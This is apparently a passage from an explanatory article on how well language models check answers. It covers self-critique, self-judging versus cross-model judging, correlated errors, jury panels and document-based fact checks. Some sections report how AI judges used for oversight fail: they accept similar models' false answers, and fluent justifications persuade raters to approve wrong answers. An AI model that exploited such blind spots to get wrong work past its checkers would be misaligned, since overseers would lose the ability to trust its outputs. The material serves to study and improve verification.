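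Stechly and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2023), who gave models two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA and recorded which answers changed. According to Stechly and colleagues, this work and a similar study of logical fallacies found very brittle improvement at best. A fuller original prompt could match some of that improvement without self-critique.

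The GPT-4 version in these experiments dates from June 2023, and many later models check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suspect that a separate round of self-checking adds little for the newer models because these models have already checked their work once. The count is rough evidence, since a model can write such phrases without checking anything.

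#### Asking narrower questions

Chain-of-Verification, a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, replaces the general question "is this correct?" with specific ones. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, the model checks its own text with fact-checking questions it writes itself. For the *Varghese* opinion, the model might ask which court decided the case, in what year, and who the plaintiff was.

Narrow questions should help with invented details, as a related technique did in the biography test by Farquhar and colleagues. But if the model has learned something false, its answers to the checking questions will repeat the error. The method remains a consistency check unless the answers come from something other than a model, such as a search of court records.

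#### Writing by one standard and judging by another

Self-critique also assumes that a model applies the same standards when it judges as when it writes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model produced something with a required property and then judged whether its output had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes. When asked to check, it replied that the example did not have all those attributes.

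In one of the twelve tests, the model had to give a right answer with a deliberately flawed explanation and later judge what it had written. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two steps. The margins of error are wide, but a developer cannot assume that a model will recognise a flaw it introduced.

If a model uses different standards to write and judge an answer, its verdict is hard to interpret, but if the standards match, the verdict may just repeat the original mistake. Such repetition may partly explain why the more consistent models in the study were also more prone to documented clinical mistakes. The association depended heavily on a test of whether a model endorses an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. The paper compares endorsing such answers with a common failure in triage, where models give broadly sensible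 advice but leave out safety warnings or the signs that a patient needs urgent care. A model that doesn't consider a warning necessary when it writes the advice is unlikely to notice that the warning is missing when it reviews the advice. But the study is observational and does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

### Judging its own answers and other models' answers

A different model might catch errors that a model overlooks in its own answers. Lu and colleagues compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family (a series such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), and those of models from other families. The main comparison used 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, all trained further after their initial training on text.

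Verifier gain is the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. It was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Self-judging produced minimal gain for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason at length.

Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they were also more likely to accept false answers from themselves or their own model family. Both can be true because a strong model's answers are mostly right, so a judge that approves nearly all of them will usually be correct while missing most of the errors. Better solvers accepted slightly fewer false answers from other families.

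To test whether similarity between models explained the pattern, Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 of the models into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured the average similarity between each pair of models. Judges accepted more false answers from generators that were more similar to them. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the judge assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result.

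They interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own reasoning. But a judge that solved the problem itself and compared answers could show the same pattern without any such bias, because similar models may make the same mistakes. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The family labels are also imperfect. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, as their full names show, so some of the "cross-family" pairs share an origin.

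Further training widened the gap between models judging their own answers and judging those of other models. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training, which raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35.4% on average. Afterwards, the models accepted more of their own false answers and gained less from judging their own work, but gained more from judging answers from other model families.

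#### When trying again can help

Verifier gain describes what happens when a system can keep asking the generator for new answers, without limit, until the verifier accepts one. In the experiments, the system stopped at ten answers and kept the tenth if the verifier had rejected the first nine. Lu and colleagues rely on the assumption that the generator has at least some chance of getting each question right.

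Suppose a generator always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong, and a verifier accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones. About 95% of the accepted first answers are true, compared with 70% of all first answers, so the verifier gain is 0.25. Retrying doesn't help, because each new attempt repeats the old answer. If the system continues until the verifier has accepted an answer to every question, it ends with the same 70 right answers. The verifier therefore helps only if the system can leave questions unanswered.

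Real generators fall in between. Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain predicted the benefit of retrying, but it will overstate that benefit where many errors are self-consistent.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

Stechly and colleagues doubt a common argument for using LLMs as judges, which relies on the computer science idea that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a long search, while checking a completed one only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. They argue that if a model mostly retrieves something close to what it has seen before, the formal difficulty of a problem has little bearing on how well the model checks it.

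Lu and colleagues found that the advantage depends on the task. They divided their nine benchmarks into two groups by how accurate the judges were compared with the solvers.

| Task | What the model has to do | What checking an answer requires | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Fill in 12 missing digits | Applying the rules to the grid | Higher |
| 3SAT | Find true/false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions | Testing each condition | Higher |
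| GSM8K | Solve grade-school maths problems | Following the calculation | Higher |
| AIME | Solve problems from an American school maths competition | Following the argument | Higher |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers | Redoing most of the calculation | Lower |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | Knowing the same everyday facts | Lower |
| MMLU, social sciences | Answer exam questions | Knowing the subject | Lower |
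| MMLU, science and maths | Answer exam questions | Knowing the subject | Lower |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Knowing the subject | Lower |

The higher gains appeared in all three arrangements, although self-judging gained little on any task. Lu and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that models could not improve their own answers on factual recall tasks but could on Sudoku with enough training.

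This fits with the information each kind of answer contains. A completed Sudoku grid holds everything needed to check it. If a model answers "Jacob Palis" when asked for a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, nothing in the name shows that it is wrong. A judge needs to know who held the post, which is also what the generator needed to know. The result is weaker evidence about computational difficulty, because the puzzles were small. The 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 combinations to try.

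A model may fail to check an answer properly even when checking is easy in principle. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still gave the wrong verdict.

#### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* looked at difficulty within three subject areas, using 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. It scored judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0.5, and so does one that guesses.

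On problems of medium difficulty, models' judging ability rose almost linearly with their solving ability. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 however capable the judge was. On hard knowledge questions, it hardly rose with the judge's ability, and on hard verbal reasoning it was below 0.5. The case studies suggest that judges do poorly on hard problems partly because the solutions they work out themselves are often wrong, and they then reject correct answers that disagree with them.

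The drop in error detection that Gupta and Joshi report for stronger generators also comes from this study. It used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B as the weaker generator and Qwen3-32B as the stronger one. In the case studies, weak generators contradicted themselves, which the judge could notice. Strong generators made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

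Filtering answers with a judge can bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. On moderately easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. A better judge helped strong generators much less. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, the gain from filtering peaked at about 0.1, and GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures will be different for newer ones.

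#### When judging is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* challenges the idea that checking is easier than solving. Across several benchmarks and model families, it found that models were often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. The gap appeared in multiple-choice questions, program writing and multi-step problems.

This result is surprisingly poor. On a question with one right answer, a judge could solve the problem without looking at the proposed answer, then compare the two answers. Its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was, so it should judge at least as accurately as it solves. A judge that does worse must be using some other method, and the proposed answer may be influencing it.

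The paper's other findings support the same conclusion. The judges were more reliable at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly correct. Explicit criteria improved their accuracy, but telling a judge what to look for doesn't give it facts it lacks.

### Justifications that persuade

A judge usually sees an explanation along with the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether these explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged each answer once on its own and once with its explanation.

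The measure, which they call *balanced verifiability*, sorts the answers into four groups and averages the results:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

The raters first judged each answer alone, which gives four groups: wrong answers they accepted (FP), wrong answers they rejected (TN), right answers they rejected (FN) and right answers they accepted (TP). Each *v* is the share of a group that the raters judged correctly once they saw the justification. Because the groups have equal weight, a rater can't score well by approving everything a strong model writes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

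The table gives results for six generators on MMLU, the set of exam questions. The two middle columns cover only answers that the raters rejected before seeing the justification.

| Generator | Accuracy | Wrong answers that raters still rejected | Right answers that raters now accepted | Balanced verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
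| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grok-4 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

After reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications, the raters accepted 93% of the right answers they had first rejected, but also about 72% of the wrong ones. The justifications therefore did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The raters still rejected far more of the wrong answers when the explanations came from OLMo2-7B, the least accurate generator.

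The size of the effect is uncertain because the raters could reason in a short scratchpad when they saw the answer alone, but had to respond at once when they saw the justification. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the missing scratchpad. In a smaller test on 40 maths problems, raters who saw the justification were right 84.8% of the time without the scratchpad and 90.8% with it. The comparison between generators is more reliable because the raters worked under the same conditions for each.

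Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it best matched the judgements of 19 undergraduates on the same 40 problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The justifications gave no visible help, though with so few students the difference may be due to chance.

The study also followed two models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through successive stages of training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training improves accuracy without consistently improving verifiability, but balanced verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the first stage to the last in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Right answers account for most of the improvement. Among wrong answers that raters had rejected on sight, the share they still rejected after reading the justification fell in all eight combinations.

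#### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of making errors easier to spot without changing the final answer. Writing the reasoning in numbered steps, making it more formal or shortening it had no consistent effect. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least confident in did not help much either. Adding doubt to every answer worked about as well, which suggests that the confidence measures failed to identify the wrong answers.

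Comparing the answer with other samples from the generator was more useful in maths. A model noted where the solutions disagreed and rewrote the justification to mention the doubtful steps. This raised balanced verifiability for all three generators tested, by 0.02 to 0.06 on MATH500 and by 0.03 to 0.08 on GSM8K. It did not work reliably on factual questions, and on TruthfulQA it lowered the score for two of the three generators. A disagreement can show the reader which step of a calculation to check, but a reader who sees two samples disagree about a fact still has to know which one is right.

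For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues split each justification into separate claims, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each one, and marked the doubtful claims in the text. Balanced verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.09 on MMLU and by 0.03 to 0.07 on TruthfulQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than the models it was checking, but it saw only the question, the response and the claim. It was also judging without documents or search results, although Zhu and colleagues describe its judgments as external information. The improvement suggests that missing knowledge caused some of the false accepts. The method does not help with false claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gets wrong.

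## Agreement among several models

A model that lacks a fact, or has learned it wrongly, may accept a false answer that a different model would reject. Many developers therefore ask several models and trust an answer when most of them agree. The mathematical case for doing so goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each of *n* voters (an odd number) is right with probability *a*, the majority is right with probability

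$$P = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, a^i (1-a)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *i* voters are right. With *a* = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. All nine are wrong about once in 50,000 questions. If *a* is below 0.5, extra voters make the majority less reliable, as do extra samples from one model.

Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Nine copies of a model that always answer alike are right 70% of the time, just like one copy, and are unanimous when wrong. Whether more judges help depends on how much different models' errors coincide, though Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the theorem leads people to expect that more judges will always help.

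### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

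When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

Exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, so people's wrong answers also match more often than the one third of the time expected from random choice. The figures therefore don't show that models share a weakness that people lack. The cause matters little for a verifier, since a second model that chooses the same wrong option will approve the first model's answer.

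When two models were both marked wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same answer more often, even if the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the HELM results. It gives a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only two percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the increase with accuracy, because two models that both know the right answer will choose it even when the key marks it wrong.

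Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

### Using one model's answers to grade another

Kim and colleagues then graded each model against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the answer key. This gives a model credit for every mistake it shares with the judge and none for a right answer that the judge got wrong.

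The table shows a hypothetical judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades two other models. In this example, the judge and each model choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
| Only the graded model right | 5 | 13 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |
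| Both wrong with the same answer | 9 | 4 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The judge accepts 9 of the weaker model's 40 false answers, so its false accept rate *F* is 0.23. If shared mistakes were only as common as expected by chance, it would accept 5. The judge also shrinks the gap between the models from 30 points to 17. It would give a model that answered everything correctly a score of at most 80.

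The leaderboard data showed the same pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. This procedure compares only the chosen options, so a judge's preference for certain writing styles cannot explain the result.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that read written answers. They first measured how alike two models are with a score they call CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

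$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the models agree on multiple-choice questions, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to the options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of the questions. If the two actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

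Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the association remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The study is correlational because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

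Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, the same trend Kim and colleagues found. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### Counting effective votes

Kohli measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

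For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the *phi coefficient*, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this figure into a number of independent votes. The average of *k* independent votes has a variance 1/*k* times that of a single vote. If the votes have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single vote. The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

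$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At the same correlation, five judges provide 1.95 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would provide only 2.56.

The effective number of votes describes how much a panel's average varies, not how accurate the panel is. To measure how much accuracy is lost when judges don't vote independently, Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, against 72.0% for the real panel. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, but Kohli estimated difficulty from how much human annotators disagreed. Items that are hard for models but easy for people could therefore account for part of the gap.

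The average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the best one 71.8%, so the panel beat the average judge but did not meaningfully beat the best. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a developer needs ground truth to find out which judge is best, and without it a panel is a safer choice than a judge picked at random.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and the label was wrong on 29 of these (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

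Some of these 29 labels may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, which has fixed right answers.

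Kohli tried several remedies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation and cut the effective votes to 1.94. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

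### Solving the problem separately

Kohli's judges chose from two or three labels, so they had few ways to be wrong. Agreement may be more informative when each model has to produce its own answer. Liu (2026) argues for this kind of consensus in *LLMs as a Jury*, a single-author preprint.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system then picked the candidate whose answer matched the largest number of these three solutions, and broke ties in favour of the answer most common among the candidates. The table compares this method with an ordinary vote over the 12 candidates. The last column gives the score for picking a correct candidate whenever one exists.

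| Benchmark | Problems | Vote over one model's answers (%) | Agreement with other models (%) | Best possible choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

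The gain of 20 points on AIME amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but was measured on many more problems. The gain on GPQA could be due to chance, although it grew to 6.6 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates. The GPQA scores are also doubtful. Liu reports grading by answer letter, but the cases described in the preprint have free-form answers, and the grader rejected some that were correct.

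The other models might have helped because they were better at the problems, not because their errors differed. Liu tested this by comparing mixed panels with panels of repeated samples from the same four models, with equal average accuracy among the members. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. The evidence that diversity itself produces a large gain comes mainly from the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Liu also acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when a panel's members differ greatly in ability.

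#### Unanimity as a verifier

A system can also ask four models the question directly and accept the answer only if they all agree. The next table gives Liu's results for such a panel. The false accept rate *F*, calculated from the other columns, is the share of the panel's wrong answers that were unanimous.

| Benchmark | Panel's answers that are right (%) | Questions with a unanimous answer (%) | Unanimous answers that are right (%) | *F* |
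|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 53.4 | 92.5 | 0.15 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 97.3 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 48.0 | 70.2 | 0.26 |
| GPQA | 36.9 | 13.1 | 76.9 | 0.05 |

A unanimous answer to a MATH-500 problem is very likely to be right, but nearly a third of the unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro are wrong. *F* is low on GPQA, but the panel rarely agreed and so rejected most of its right answers too. On GSM8K, about half of the few wrong answers were unanimous, which could reflect mistakes by the models or in the answer key.

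Liu looked at the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but worded differently from the key. In another case, the models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the key had it per gram. On a question about a particle accelerator, all four made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the key's 3,536.

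The same idea works for programs. Liu had the four models write code for 164 tasks and ran their programs on the same inputs. When all the outputs matched, the chosen program passed the separate correctness tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they did not. This method runs the programs but compares their outputs only with one another, so it is still a consistency check.

### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

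The errors in Liu's mixed panels had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel. Agreement could still be useful, because the correlation measures only whether two models are wrong on the same question, not whether they give the same answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models can easily both be wrong and still disagree. But when two models both get a true/false verdict wrong, they always agree.

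Liu combines these effects in a formula that uses the models' average accuracy, *a*, the correlation between their errors, *r*, and the *shared-error rate*, *s*. The shared-error rate is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the same wrong answer that other models tend to give.

The derivation assumes that each question has its own probability *p* of being answered correctly, which is the same for every model. Across questions, *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters *ak* and (1 − *a*)*k*, so the average of *p* is *a*. The models answer any given question independently, but their errors are correlated across the full set of questions because the same questions are hard for all of them.

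In this model, the correlation between two models' errors is the variance of *p* divided by *a*(1 − *a*), which equals 1/(*k* + 1). Setting this equal to *r* gives *k* = 1/*r* − 1. The chance that all *M* models are wrong is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup> over the beta distribution. All *M* must then give the shared wrong answer, which happens with probability *s*<sup>*M*</sup>. The result is

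$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next model errs, given that the previous *j* models erred. For three models with *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3, *k* is 2.33. The first model errs with probability 0.7/2.33 = 0.30. A question that one model gets wrong is more likely to be hard, so if the first model errs, the second errs with probability 1.7/3.33 = 0.51. If both err, the third errs with probability 2.7/4.33 = 0.62. The probability that all three err is the product of these, 0.095.

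For true/false verdicts, *s* = 1, so the three models agree on a wrong verdict 9.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would do so 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the question allows many answers and *s* = 0.5, the chance that they agree on a wrong answer falls to 0.095 × 0.5³ = 1.2%.

In the same calculation, all three models are right on 46% of questions, and a unanimous true/false verdict is right 83% of the time, compared with 93% for independent models. With *s* = 0.5, a unanimous answer is right 97% of the time. Adding models to a true/false panel helps only slowly. Nine such models would still agree on a wrong verdict 2.1% of the time, about a thousand times as often as independent ones.

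Kohli's data provide a rough check on the correlation part of the formula. For a panel with the average accuracy (0.675) and error correlation (0.391) of Kohli's, the product predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 4.7% of items, and the observed rate was 5.1%.

The weaker part of the formula is *s*, because a question can have more than one popular wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the formula predicted that the whole panel would agree on a wrong answer 41% of the time, but the real figure was 14%. Liu then measured how often wrong answers fell on each of the most popular choices and replaced *s*<sup>*M*</sup> with the sum of those shares, each raised to the power *M*. This lowered the prediction to 15.5% and the average error over seven benchmarks to 0.9 percentage points. Measuring any of these inputs requires questions with known answers, so a developer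 cannot work out the risk for a new subject without such questions.

#### Why two measurements of shared error differ

Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred consistently in another. Kim and colleagues report a figure of 60%, but they counted something different.

Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong. Model B answers 50 of them correctly, gives the same wrong answer as A on 30, and gives a different wrong answer on 20. Kim and colleagues would look only at the 50 questions that both models got wrong, and report 30 out of 50, or 60%. Tan and colleagues also included the questions that the second model got right, and counted a shared error only if the second model gave the first model's wrong answer in every sample. If B did so on 10 questions, they would report 10 out of 100, or 10%, for the same two models.

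The question format widens the difference because HELM's questions each have three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues used free-form answers, which leave more room for models to disagree. Their figure also comes from one pair of models, compared in one direction, and the second model was much larger.

If B checks A's answers by answering each question once and comparing, it accepts 30 of the 100 false answers in this example. The false accept rate needed to judge B as a verifier is therefore 30%, and neither of the earlier figures measures it.

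### Discussion before the vote

Liu's models worked separately, but many systems let models read one another's answers and revise their own, so that a model with better evidence can change the others' answers. The answers are then no longer independent, which makes agreement among them less informative. Xu and colleagues found that a model may abandon a right answer when other agents agree on a wrong one.

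Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how models' influence on one another builds up in groups. Dhayalkar tested eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) on 45 claims. Some claims were true, some were common falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, and the rest had no settled answer. Dhayalkar wrote a starting estimate of a claim's probability into the model's chat history, as if the model had already given it. The next message gave an estimate attributed to another agent, and Dhayalkar then measured the model's new estimate.

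If two agents averaged their estimates, each new estimate would lie between the two old ones. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new estimates fell outside that range. The two smallest models raised their estimates about as much for false claims as for true ones, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever they read rather than weighing evidence.

Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 agents, all copies of one model, for eight rounds. On false claims, the average final estimate was 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79% for Gemma-3-4B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. For a given model, changing which agents could talk to each other moved the result by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

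In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, four of the eight models drifted towards believing false claims and the other four rejected them. Model size did not determine the outcome, since Qwen2.5-3B rejected false claims that Qwen2.5-7B came to accept.

The agents exchanged percentages without giving arguments, and they never voted. The study therefore provides little evidence about debates in which larger models of different kinds present evidence, but it shows that a group can become more confident without learning anything. Developers who have models discuss a question should record each model's answer beforehand, because agreement among those first answers is better evidence of correctness than agreement after the discussion.

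### Judges of different kinds

Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most when the judge came from a different model family than the generator. A judge with a different design might help even more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the LLMs were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied the same written criteria to material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, and human ratings served as the correct answers.

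Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 of Jev's most confident wrong ratings. The LLM judges gave the same wrong rating in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

These were mostly judgements of quality, not fact, and some of the "errors" are open to dispute. Human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors. The raters also worked from the original instructions, while the models read rewritten criteria, so all the models may have missed the same unstated convention. On yes/no checks of health advice, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. The Decider is not fully separate from the LLM judges, because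 an OpenAI model labelled some of its training data.

The overlap limited how much combining judges could help. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the results of a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to an LLM judge. With the three LLM judges above, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Combining the judges' verdicts in a jury did not clearly improve on the most accurate judge. Sending only the less confident cases to an LLM judge did save money, because the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

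## Checking claims against documents

A document check brings in evidence from outside the models, such as an encyclopedia article, a court ruling or a medical guideline, so it can reject a false answer even when every model on a panel gives it. Adding another model to the panel adds another verdict based on much the same training text.

In automated systems, an LLM usually still gives the verdict. This is easier than judging without a reference, because the LLM only has to recognise whether the supplied passage contains the fact, rather than recall the fact itself.

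### One answer, step by step

Suppose a model answers a question about Czech history with this paragraph:

> The Battle of White Mountain took place near Prague in 1620. The Bohemian army lost to the forces of Emperor Ferdinand II and the Catholic League. Frederick V, the king of Bohemia, fled Prague. He died in 1648.

The last sentence is false, since Frederick died in 1632. In a document check, an LLM first splits the paragraph into claims that each state one thing, and replaces words such as "he" with names so that each claim makes sense on its own. A search program then looks for passages about each claim, and a verifier judges whether any passage entails it.

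| Claim | What the passage states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Battle of White Mountain took place near Prague | The battlefield was just outside Prague | Supported |
| The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620 | The battle was on 8 November 1620 | Supported |
| The Bohemian army lost to the forces of Ferdinand II | Ferdinand's army and its allies won | Supported |
| The Bohemian army lost to the forces of the Catholic League | The League fought on Ferdinand's side | Supported |
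| Frederick V was king of Bohemia | The Bohemian estates elected him in 1619 | Supported |
| Frederick V fled Prague | He left the city after the defeat | Supported |
| Frederick V of Bohemia died in 1648 | He died in Mainz in 1632 | Not supported |

Finally, the system combines the verdicts. It can report that the source supports six of the seven claims, or delete the last sentence and keep the rest.

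A verifier could also reject any answer that contains an unsupported claim, but this rule becomes very strict for long answers. If the verifier accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every claim in an entirely correct 30-claim biography only 21% of the time.

### FActScore

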